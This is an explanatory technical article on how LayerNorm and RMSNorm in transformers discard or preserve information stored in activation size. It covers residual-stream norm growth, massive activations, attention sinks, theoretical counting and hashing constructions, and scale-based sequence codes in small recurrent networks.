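# Normalization layers, residual-stream norm growth and massive activations: what transformers can store in the size of an activation

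## Transformers, normalization layers and magnitude codes

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence as a list of vectors, one for each item, and revises those vectors in many small steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models have since used some version of it. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. Normalization layers inside the network rescale vectors to a standard size. Engineers include them to make training faster and more stable.

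Normalization layers also limit what the network can store. Every computation begins by resetting the length of a vector, so roughly speaking, only the vector's direction can carry information. There are exceptions, and they matter to anyone trying to work out what a trained network is doing from its internal values. Much of that work assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction, and methods built on that assumption will miss any information stored in sizes instead.

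### The residual stream

The model keeps one vector for each token. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers called coordinates. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 coordinates per token. A stack of blocks then revises the vector. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each layer has one block of each kind, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 64 blocks.

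A block does not replace the vector. It computes a correction and adds it. If h is the vector before the block, h′ the vector after it, and F the block's own computation, then the update in most current models is

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

where Norm stands for a normalization layer. Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and blocks pass information to each other by adding to it ("writing") and by applying learned matrices to it ("reading"). Whatever one block writes stays there until another block cancels it.

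Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor that varies from one vector to the next. This simplification is sensible for many purposes. But the scaling factor depends on the vector's length, so any analysis of what that length can store has to include that factor.

### Attention, feed-forward blocks and the final prediction

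An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that token. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, and divides by a constant. The result is a list of scores s₁ to sₙ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

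aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then averages the values using these weights, and a further matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute its full weight across tokens even when none of them holds useful information. The overall size of the scores controls how concentrated the weights are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the largest weight to about 0.87.

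The feed-forward block in the original transformer multiplied a vector of 512 coordinates by a matrix to get 2,048 numbers, set the negative ones to zero, and multiplied by a second matrix to return to 512. Current models usually compute two sets of intermediate numbers, pass one through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiply the two sets together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for the Llama family. This multiplication lets the output grow with the square of the input, which is one way a block can produce a very large number in a single step.

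After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into predicted probabilities. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) write out the full equations for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. In those equations, every readout, meaning every computation that takes information from the residual stream, works on a normalized vector, both in the blocks and in the final prediction.

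### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The first normalization layer of this type came from work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in. In such a network the inputs to each unit tend to grow or shrink a little at every step. Over a long sequence the changes compound, and the gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight) explode or vanish. An earlier method, batch normalization, standardized each unit's input using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples. That worked poorly for sequences of different lengths and for small batches. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, took the mean and spread over the units of a single layer for a single example instead. Applied to a vector x with d coordinates, their formula is

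LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and σ is their standard deviation. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division did the useful work and that subtracting the mean did very little. They dropped the subtraction and the bias that went with it in the normalizer:

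RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

They compared the two on a range of tasks. In one English–German translation system, the network without normalization scored 21.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. LayerNorm raised this to 22.6 and RMSNorm to 22.4, a small difference, but a thousand training steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. Across all their models, RMSNorm reduced running time by 7% to 64%. These networks were small by current standards, but RMSNorm is still widely used. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use it.

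For example, the vector (1, 2, 2, 4) has a norm of 5 and an rms of 2.5. With every gain set to 1, RMSNorm returns (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 2.25, and returns about (−1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61). Both outputs have a norm of exactly 2, the square root of the number of coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the output norm is 64, whatever the input's norm.

The two outputs differ here, but in trained language models the difference nearly disappears. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, point out that subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that on average the vectors had almost no component in that direction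 even before normalization.

The gain is the only part of RMSNorm that training can change. In the update given above, a learned matrix always follows the normalization layer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, note that multiplying the gain into that matrix therefore gives exactly the same function, so the gain adds nothing to what the model can compute. It does help the model learn. When they trained a Llama-style model of 0.12 billion parameters without gains, its final loss (prediction error) was 0.028 higher, and still 0.015 higher after they retuned the learning rate. Because the gain is the same for every token, it cannot restore a particular token's original length.

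### Pre-norm and post-norm

The original transformer, by Vaswani and colleagues, placed the normalization layer differently, using h′ = LayerNorm(h + F(h)). In this design, now known as post-norm, the layer normalizes the running total itself, so the stream returns to a standard size after every block.

Post-norm models were hard to train without a warm-up, a period at the start in which the learning rate rises slowly from almost zero. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced the problem to the position of the normalization layer. Using a simplified model of an untrained network, they proved that post-norm produces large gradients near the output, and that these make large early updates unstable. On a German–English translation task, their post-norm model reached a BLEU score of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Moving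 the normalization layer to the input of each block kept the gradients moderate, and the resulting models reached comparable quality without warm-up.

This second arrangement is pre-norm, with the update h′ = h + F(Norm(h)). The block F receives a normalized copy of h, and its output is added to the original h, so normalization never resets the size of the running sum. Gupta and colleagues found that the norm of the stream grows with depth, steeply in some models, while the norm of the normalized copies stays close to √d.

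Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the use of pre-norm as remarkably consistent across major models, though it is not universal. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 as post-norm, and Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each block. Results from ordinary pre-norm models may not apply to these OLMo 2 models or to Gemma 3.

So the residual stream of a pre-norm model has a length that no block receives directly. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) states that attention depends "primarily" on a vector's direction and not on its raw norm. The word "primarily" leaves some room for magnitude to affect attention, and how much depends on what one means by magnitude.

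### Three meanings of "magnitude code"

A magnitude code is a representation that carries information in its size as well as its direction. The idea covers at least three different things, and normalization affects them differently.

The simplest magnitude code is a length code, which stores information in the length of the whole vector. For example, a network could mark a token as important by doubling every coordinate of its vector. A normalization layer removes that signal from its output.

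An activation can get "bigger" because the whole vector grows or because one component grows relative to the rest. Normalization removes the first kind of change but not the second. For example, a model might record how favourable a film review is by how much of the vector points along a "positive sentiment" direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates this from length by splitting a vector x into its norm r and its unit vector u = x/r, then measuring c, the dot product of u with a unit vector along the concept direction. Suppose x has 3 units along the sentiment direction and 4 units at right angles to it, so r is 5 and c is 0.6. Doubling the whole vector makes r equal to 10 but leaves c at 0.6, and the blocks receive the same input as before. Doubling only the sentiment component raises c to about 0.83, which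 changes the blocks' input.

A stacked code stores several items in the same coordinates at different scales, for example one token at full size, the next at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a code in small recurrent networks trained to memorize and repeat short sequences. Dividing the whole vector by one number preserves the ratios between the items, so it does not erase a stacked code as it would a length code. But later computation has to separate the small items from the large ones, which is harder than reading a direction.

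Distinguishing these resolves some apparent contradictions. Aparin and Gaintseva tried to predict concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from a vector's norm alone in seven language models, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against a length code for those concepts, but it has no bearing on whether a network can stack several tokens at different scales. The results from the recurrent networks do not establish that a transformer does this.

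### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named them massive activations. Their working definition is a value with magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same set of vectors. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short sentence were massive activations. They always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token or at the first full stop or line break, and barely changed with the text. The same study found that other coordinates were fairly large at most tokens, but these are distinct from massive activations.

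The tokens that hold massive activations also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found sinks while trying to run models on very long texts. When they saved memory by keeping only the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. They argued that surplus attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention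 Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports that explanation. It reports sinks even in small models, but finds none in models of up to a billion parameters when softmax is replaced with an attention function whose weights need not sum to one.

Three questions remain about the size of activations in a pre-norm transformer. How much of the information in a magnitude code survives a normalization layer and reaches a readout? Why does the norm of the residual stream grow with depth, when each block receives a copy rescaled to a standard length? And what do the few extreme values do, if the normalization layer scales them down before any block can use them?

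## What the normalization formulas discard and what they keep

We can partly work out how much of a magnitude code survives normalization from the formulas for LayerNorm and RMSNorm alone. These formulas apply to every vector and every setting of the weights, so training cannot get around the limits they impose. They prevent any direct reading of a vector's length but leave several indirect ways to read it.

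### The length of the whole vector

Multiply every coordinate of a vector h by a positive number α. The rms grows by the same factor, so rms(αh) = α · rms(h), and the two factors cancel:

RMSNorm(αh) = g ⊙ αh / (α · rms(h)) = g ⊙ h / rms(h) = RMSNorm(h)

For example, (3, 4, 0, 0) has an rms of 2.5, and with every gain set to 1, RMSNorm returns (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The vector (30, 40, 0, 0) has an rms of 25, and RMSNorm returns the same output. LayerNorm has the same property, because scaling a vector by α also scales the mean and standard deviation of its coordinates by α.

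Zhang and Sennrich called this property re-scaling invariance. In a pre-norm transformer, it means that F(Norm(αh)) = F(Norm(h)) when F is any block or the final map to next-token scores.

Training cannot undo this loss by adjusting the gain and bias, although it can with batch normalization. Gupta and colleagues explain that batch normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, shared by all examples, so a learned gain and bias for that coordinate can fully reverse the normalization.

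### The mean, the gain and the stabilizing constant

LayerNorm also removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change its output. For example, LayerNorm returns about (0.70, 1.26, −0.98, −0.98) for both (3, 4, 0, 0) and (13, 14, 10, 10), while RMSNorm returns about (1.09, 1.18, 0.84, 0.84) for the second vector.

The choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm hardly affects what a model can store, because subtracting the mean removes only one direction out of thousands, and a designer can move that loss elsewhere in the network. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) do this in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* by subtracting the mean from each column of the weight matrices that feed a LayerNorm. The outputs of those matrices then have a mean of zero for any input, and so do sums of those outputs, so the method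 works across residual connections. LayerNorm then has no mean left to subtract, and RMSNorm can replace it without changing the model's predictions. Guo and colleagues found that this made inference 2% to 12% faster.

If all the gains are equal, the output keeps the input's direction; otherwise it turns toward the coordinates with larger gains. A gain of zero removes its coordinate. Applying gains of (2, 1, 1, 1) to the example above gives (2.4, 1.6, 0, 0). The angle from the first axis falls from 53 to 34 degrees, and the norm rises from 2 to about 2.9. With unequal gains, the output's norm varies from one token to another, but it depends only on the input's direction, not its norm.

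Real implementations depart from exact invariance in one small way. They add a constant ε under the square root to prevent division by zero:

rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d + ε)

The constant ε does not grow with the vector, so very short vectors come out shorter than long ones. With ε = 0.00001, a vector whose rms is 1 before normalization comes out with an rms of 0.999995. For an input rms of 0.01 the output is 0.95, for 0.001 it is 0.30, and for 0.0001 it is 0.03. A length code could therefore work for vectors with an rms near or below √ε, which is about 0.003 here. Typical activations are much larger. Their median magnitude in Llama 2 7B is 0.2, and at that size the constant makes almost no difference.

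### Turning size into angle

Normalization preserves the ratios between coordinates, up to fixed gains. The ratio of output i to output j is (gᵢ/gⱼ) · (hᵢ/hⱼ), and gᵢ/gⱼ is the same for every token. A size can therefore pass through normalization if the vector also contains another value to compare it with.

The simplest arrangement uses a constant reference coordinate. Suppose one coordinate always equals 10 and another holds a value n. After normalization, n contributes n/√(n² + 10²) of the vector's length. The table gives this share for several values of n, with this reference and with a larger one.

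| Value n | Share beside a reference of 10 | Share beside a reference of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.71 |

The size is now encoded as an angle, which any block can read, but the code saturates. With a reference of 10, raising n from 1 to 10 changes the share by 0.61, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the share by 0.005. Adding one unit to n has a thousand times less effect at n = 100 than at n = 1. A larger reference delays saturation, but small values then produce tiny shares that the next block must amplify.

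*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) works out the downside of this trade-off for a counting task. The model has a single attention head and no feed-forward block, skip path or position information. It receives a string of letters and spaces up to L characters long, with a boundary symbol at the end, and must output the number of spaces, n. In the version relevant here, a LayerNorm sits between the attention head and the readout, much like the final normalization layer in a language model.

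Before normalization, the vector at the boundary symbol is proportional to A + nC, where A comes from the boundary symbol and each space adds one C. The fixed vector A serves as the reference. When A and C are at right angles, normalization turns the count into the angle arctan(ωn), where ω is the length of C divided by the length of A. A linear readout can then produce

n / √(1 + ω²n²)

which falls short of n by at most ω²n³/2. To give the right answer after rounding, the error has to stay below one half for every count up to L, so ω must be about L^(−3/2). For strings of up to 100 characters, ω is 1/1,000. All the counts then lie within 6 degrees of each other, and the readout has to amplify the differences between them a thousandfold. At n = 100 it returns 99.50, just close enough to round correctly.

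Shaffy and colleagues proved that normalization can let a model count using learned vectors with smaller norms, even though the count starts out as a magnitude. For a fixed model width, the largest norm that any single learned vector needs grows in proportion to L when the model has softmax attention and no normalization, but only as L^(3/4) when it has a LayerNorm with a learned gain after attention.

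The explanation is that softmax attention already compresses the count. Its weights sum to one, so the count enters as n/(n + γ), where γ is the weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space. LayerNorm cancels that division and replaces it with a gentler one. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary symbol, the softmax divisor grows by 10% and the LayerNorm divisor by only 0.5%. The learned gain helps by providing part of the amplification. Without it, the readout must provide all of it, and the required norm grows as L^(3/2).

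The position of the normalization layer matters a lot. When Shaffy and colleagues normalized the token embeddings before attention and allowed no learned gain, the attention scores could not exceed a fixed limit. As a result, beyond some length, no choice of weights let a linear readout give the right count. Either a learned gain or learned query and key matrices removed the limit, and ordinary transformers have both.

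The type of readout also matters, because a linear readout needs evenly spaced counts, while a classifier, which scores each possible count and picks the highest, only needs them in order. Saturation pushes the counts together without changing their order, so the classifier's weights can stay small at any length, but telling the counts apart requires more numerical precision. In trained versions of the model, the smallest gap between the winning score and the runner-up fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to about 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. A language model's final layer is also a classifier over its vocabulary, so the relevant limit there is probably precision rather than weight size.

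### Using normalization to compare counts

The loss of length is sometimes useful in theoretical work on what transformers can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses it to check whether two tokens hold the same count.

Their problem arises because attention computes averages. A head that attends equally to the first i tokens can find the fraction of them with some property, x/i, but not the count x itself. Suppose the count is 3 at position 10 and again at position 20. The head produces 0.3 at one position and 0.15 at the other, so a direct comparison would miss the match. But a head can also compute 1/i, by attending equally to all the tokens and giving the first a value of 1 and the rest 0. Merrill and Sabharwal put both numbers into a vector of four coordinates and normalize it to unit length:

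φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) / norm = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The position i appears in every coordinate, so it cancels, and both tokens in the example get the vector (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The negative copies keep the mean at zero, so the construction works with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Merrill and Sabharwal call this construction the layer-norm hash.

To compare a count q at one token with a count k at another, an attention head takes the dot product of their hashes:

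φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Setting the dot product equal to 1 and squaring both sides gives (q − k)² = 0, so it reaches 1 only when the counts are equal. For counts of 3 and 4 it is about 0.997. A head that attends only to the highest score will therefore select the token with the matching count.

This lookup lets a transformer use its own earlier output as memory. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To simulate one, the transformer writes out a record of each step. It reads a tape cell by using the hash to find the most recent step that wrote to that cell. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer built this way can carry out t steps of any Turing machine by generating t intermediate tokens.

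Merrill and Sabharwal's proof relies on some generous assumptions: that numerical precision increases with the length of the input, that a head can put all its weight on the highest score, and that each block can select a few coordinates before normalizing. Precision matters because neighbouring counts quickly become hard to separate. The dot product for i and i − 1 differs from 1 by about 1/(2i⁴). At i = 100 that is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. A standard pre-norm block also normalizes the whole stream at once, so the four coordinates of the hash would share a divisor with everything else in the vector.

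Normalization can also enlarge a weak signal. Shaffy and colleagues describe a construction by Chiang and Cholak in which a transformer decides whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The transformer's answer is correct at every length, but its confidence drops toward one half as the string grows. Adding LayerNorm scales the shrinking signal back up and keeps its confidence high.

Many other proofs avoid the problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) replaces each stored 0 with (1, −1, 1, −1), each 1 with (1, 1, −1, −1) and each −1 with (−1, −1, 1, 1). Each of these vectors has a mean of 0 and an rms of 1, so LayerNorm leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) omits normalization from most of its constructions and points to the same encoding as a way to restore it. It keeps normalization only in the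 constructions that extend Merrill and Sabharwal's work and need LayerNorm for the hash. Proofs based on the ±1 encoding show that a transformer can work with normalization without storing anything in magnitudes, so they are not evidence that magnitude codes are useful.

### Interference through a shared divisor

The shared divisor affects ordinary computation as well. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, start from the observation that some attention heads use only part of the information in a vector. A head that attends to the previous token, for example, needs only the position of each token. Suppose different kinds of information occupy independent subspaces, so that

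x = x_position + x_identity + …

Without normalization, a weight matrix can extract x_position and ignore the rest of the vector. After normalization, it gets x_position divided by the norm of the whole vector. If the position part has length 3 and a perpendicular identity part has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the position part comes out at 0.6. For another token with the same position part but an identity part of length 6, the position part comes out at about 0.45, so the position signal is about 25% weaker.

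Menary and colleagues proved that pre-norm attention avoids this only if every subspace keeps a constant norm and all the subspaces are at right angles to each other. A subspace with a constant norm cannot store anything in its size, so each subspace loses one degree of freedom. If one subspace varies in size, normalization shrinks all the others whenever it grows. A model could use this effect to shrink all its other features by enlarging a single coordinate.

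The harm depends on where the rescaling occurs. Rescaling a query changes all of that head's scores by the same factor, so the top-scoring token stays on top. Rescaling the keys can change each token's score by a different amount. If the best token scores 10 and the runner-up 9.5, a 6% increase in the runner-up's key raises its score to 10.07. A head that concentrates on one token then switches to the wrong one, which Menary and colleagues call circuit collapse.

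They looked for the effect in small transformers trained on addition problems. In the pre-norm model, 90% of the norms of attended vectors fell within 20% of the median, a narrower spread than in a model that normalized queries, keys and values after extracting them. They then added random noise to the norms of queries and keys. At a noise level of 11%, about 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns moved to a different token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%. Noise of 1% on queries, keys and attention outputs in every layer cut accuracy by about 10%, mostly by affecting heads that spread their attention over several tokens.

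These results show that the models are sensitive to changes in norm, but not that interference causes errors in normal use. The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues say they did not observe interference directly. The natural 20% spread is also not comparable to the added noise, because the weights were trained with that spread and may compensate for it. Normalizing after extraction, which should remove the interference, did not improve accuracy. On problems like those in training, accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 91.4% for pre-norm. On problems harder than any in training, it was 46.8%, compared with 66.7%.

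### Length as resistance to change

The skip path carries the length of h forward, although no block receives it. The next vector is h + u, where the block's output u depends only on the normalized copy of h. Two vectors that point in the same direction therefore receive the same update, whatever their lengths, but the update turns the longer one less.

If u has length 20 and is perpendicular to h, it turns a vector of length 100 by arctan(20/100), or 11.3 degrees. It turns a vector of length 200 by only 5.7 degrees. More generally,

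Norm(αh + u) = Norm(h + u/α)

so making a vector α times longer has the same effect on the next readout as dividing the update by α. Long vectors resist change. If the residual stream grows with depth, later blocks have to write longer updates to turn it as far as earlier blocks did. At a token with a massive activation of 2,600, a perpendicular update of length 20 turns the vector by less than half a degree.

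Length can also become readable this way. Two vectors that differ only in length give a block the same normalized input, so the block adds the same update to both. The results point in different directions, and the next block can use the difference. Suppose a block takes a vector of length n and adds 10 to a coordinate that was zero, for instance through a bias. That coordinate serves as a reference, and the next normalization turns n into an angle relative to it. A pre-norm transformer can therefore convert a length code into a direction in a single block, with the saturation described earlier.

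### How normalization responds to small changes

The derivative of the normalization layer makes these effects precise. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Take y = x/r, where r is the rms of x, and leave out the gain and ε for now. Changing coordinate xⱼ affects yᵢ directly if i = j, and it affects every yᵢ through r. The derivative of r with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/(d·r), so

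∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(d·r³)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since d·r² is the squared norm of x, the whole matrix is

J = (1/r) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use this formula to study how small disturbances spread through language models.

The part in parentheses is a projection that removes any change along x and leaves perpendicular changes alone. The factor 1/r then divides what remains by r, which is proportional to the length of x. For x = (3, 4, 0, 0), a small step along x has no effect on the output, and a step of length 0.1 perpendicular to x changes the output by 0.04. For x = (30, 40, 0, 0), the same perpendicular step changes the output by 0.004.

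A learned gain scales each row of the matrix by its value for that coordinate. The constant ε lets a little of the radial change through. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* shows that, with ε included in r, the term in parentheses multiplies a radial change by ε/r² instead of zero. For a vector with an rms of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this factor is about 0.00001. For a vector much shorter than √ε, the factor is close to 1, and the normalization layer acts almost like multiplication by a constant.

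Because the skip path adds h back, the Jacobian of a complete block is I plus the Jacobian of the path through normalization and F. Jaca and colleagues point out that the identity term preserves exactly the radial change that the projection removes. In derivative form, this is the argument that a small change in length doesn't affect the output of F but remains in the stream. The normalization Jacobian also applies in the backward pass, where its 1/r factor makes the gradients passed back through normalization smaller for longer vectors.

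### From possible to learned

The negative results in this algebra apply to every trained model because, apart from the effect of ε, no set of weights lets a block recover a length that normalization has just removed. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps effectively. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes relating such formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

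The counting model shows that even in a tiny network, training can fall far short of what the weights could do. Shaffy and colleagues trained it from random weights and limited the norm of every learned vector. With normalization after attention and no learned gain, the longest string the model could count grew with the limit almost exactly as the theory predicted. With a learned gain, training fell well short. At a limit of 3,000, there are weights that can count strings of at least 86,535 characters, but the trained models reached only 10,000. When they trained the version without normalization by ordinary gradient descent, most of the models came close to correct rounding but didn't reach it.

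The evidence from this work is weaker for large language models. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, Shaffy and colleagues found that the internal vectors for neighbouring high counts lie closer together than those for neighbouring low counts. A saturating code would produce that pattern, but softmax averaging also brings high counts closer together, so the pattern does not establish that the model uses a reference coordinate.

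## Small recurrent networks that store sequences by scale

Training can produce a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat short sequences, and the smallest ones learned to mark each item's position by the size at which they stored it. These networks have no normalization layers, so nothing resets the size of their internal state.

### The repeat task

Each sequence had one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a marker, the network had to output the same tokens in the same order, and it received each token it produced as its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained the network on a million such sequences and tested it on 5,000 others.

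The networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which keep a single state vector h and update it at every step:

h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ u

Here u is a candidate state that depends on the new token and the old state. The gate z is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which set the fraction of each coordinate of the old state that u replaces. By the end of the input, the state, a single vector, has to hold the whole sequence. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 coordinates. The smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without an error, the one with 64 coordinates repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated essentially all of them.

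In networks with 1,024 coordinates, individual gates closed sharply at different moments, which froze a separate group of coordinates for each position. In networks with 64 coordinates, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network wrote each new token to the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

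### How peeling works

Suppose A, B and C are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the network stores the first three positions at scales of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The sequence A B C becomes

h = A + 0.5B + 0.25C

The largest component is A, so the network outputs A and subtracts it, which leaves 0.5B + 0.25C. B is now the largest, so the network outputs B and subtracts 0.5B. That leaves 0.25C, and the network outputs C. The GRU can do this subtraction because it receives each output token as its next input and then removes that token from the state.

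Repeated tokens can still be decoded if each step subtracts only the scale for that position, not the whole component. For example, the sequence A B A is stored as 1.25A + 0.5B. Subtracting 1·A leaves 0.25A + 0.5B, so the next token is B, and the remaining 0.25A gives the final A.

The scales have to shrink fast enough for each item to outweigh everything after it. The worst case is a token followed by many copies of another. If each scale is half the previous one, A followed by eight Bs gives A + 0.996B, so A barely outweighs the Bs. Csordás and colleagues built a toy version of the code with a ratio of 0.4, which keeps the sum of all later items below 0.67 of the current one, however long the sequence. All five training runs of the toy model reached perfect accuracy.

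Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy code the ninth item has a scale of about 0.0007, but in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. The GRUs still learned onion representations easily in bf16, perhaps because many coordinates hold copies of the same information.

A linear readout cannot recover the middle token of such a sequence. To find the second token of A B C, it would have to give the highest score to the token with the middle coefficient. But a linear score either rises or falls steadily as a token's coefficient grows, so the readout can pick out only the token with the largest or smallest coefficient. Giving each token its own weights does not help, because the same readout has to work for all six orders of A, B and C.

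In return, the scale code needs only 30 directions, which can all be perpendicular even in 48 dimensions. A network that gives every combination of token and position its own direction needs 30 × 9 = 270, far more than can be perpendicular in 64 dimensions.

### Editing the stored sequence

Csordás and colleagues tested these explanations by editing the final state and checking whether the network then produced the edited sequence. They used a linear method to look for a separate set of directions for each position, learning a rotation of the state and assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence's state. A second version did the same for pairs of adjacent tokens.

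The scale-based method replaces the token at position j by adding a scaled difference between two token vectors:

h′ = h + s ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

The method learns the token vectors e and the parameters g, γ, β and b, with one value of each parameter per coordinate. The main term is γʲ, which shrinks exponentially with position when γ is below 1. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

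| Coordinates in the state | Linear, single positions | Linear, adjacent pairs | Scale-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the accuracy of the scale-based method fell to 21%.

The scale-based edit works at every size, so its success alone does not identify the code. The method has a separate decay rate for each coordinate, and a mixture of rates can roughly imitate gates that close one after another. Both linear methods fail only on the networks with 48 and 64 coordinates, which relied on scale. The network with 128 coordinates falls in between. The networks with 256 or more coordinates had linear codes, for single positions in the two largest and for adjacent pairs in the rest.

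Results were similar for separate decoders trained to read the sequence from the final state of the 64-coordinate networks. A linear decoder recovered 1% of sequences and a small feed-forward network recovered 4%. A new GRU recovered 25% without feedback and 98% with it, and a decoder built to peel recovered 97%. The final state contained the information, but decoders that tried to read every position at once could rarely recover it.

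Csordás and colleagues trained 64-coordinate networks that did not receive their own outputs as input. These networks also solved the task, but they stored the sequence linearly. Linear edits of adjacent pairs worked 95% of the time, and scale-based edits worked 41% of the time. Small size alone therefore does not produce the scale-based code, and the linear method can work on small networks.

### What normalization would do to the code

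Rescaling this code to length 1 preserves the order of the items because it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. For example, A + 0.5B + 0.25C becomes about 0.87A + 0.44B + 0.22C, and the ratios are still 4:2:1. Peeling still works as long as the amounts subtracted shrink by that factor too.

This factor depends on the sequence, which can cause decoding errors. The sequence A A B becomes 1.5A + 0.25B, or about 0.99A + 0.16B after normalization. A decoder that subtracts the usual 1·A is left with −0.01A + 0.16B and reads the second token as B instead of A. Knowing the number of items would solve the problem. The scales of three items always add up to 1.75, so a 6:1 ratio of A to B can only mean 1.5A + 0.25B.

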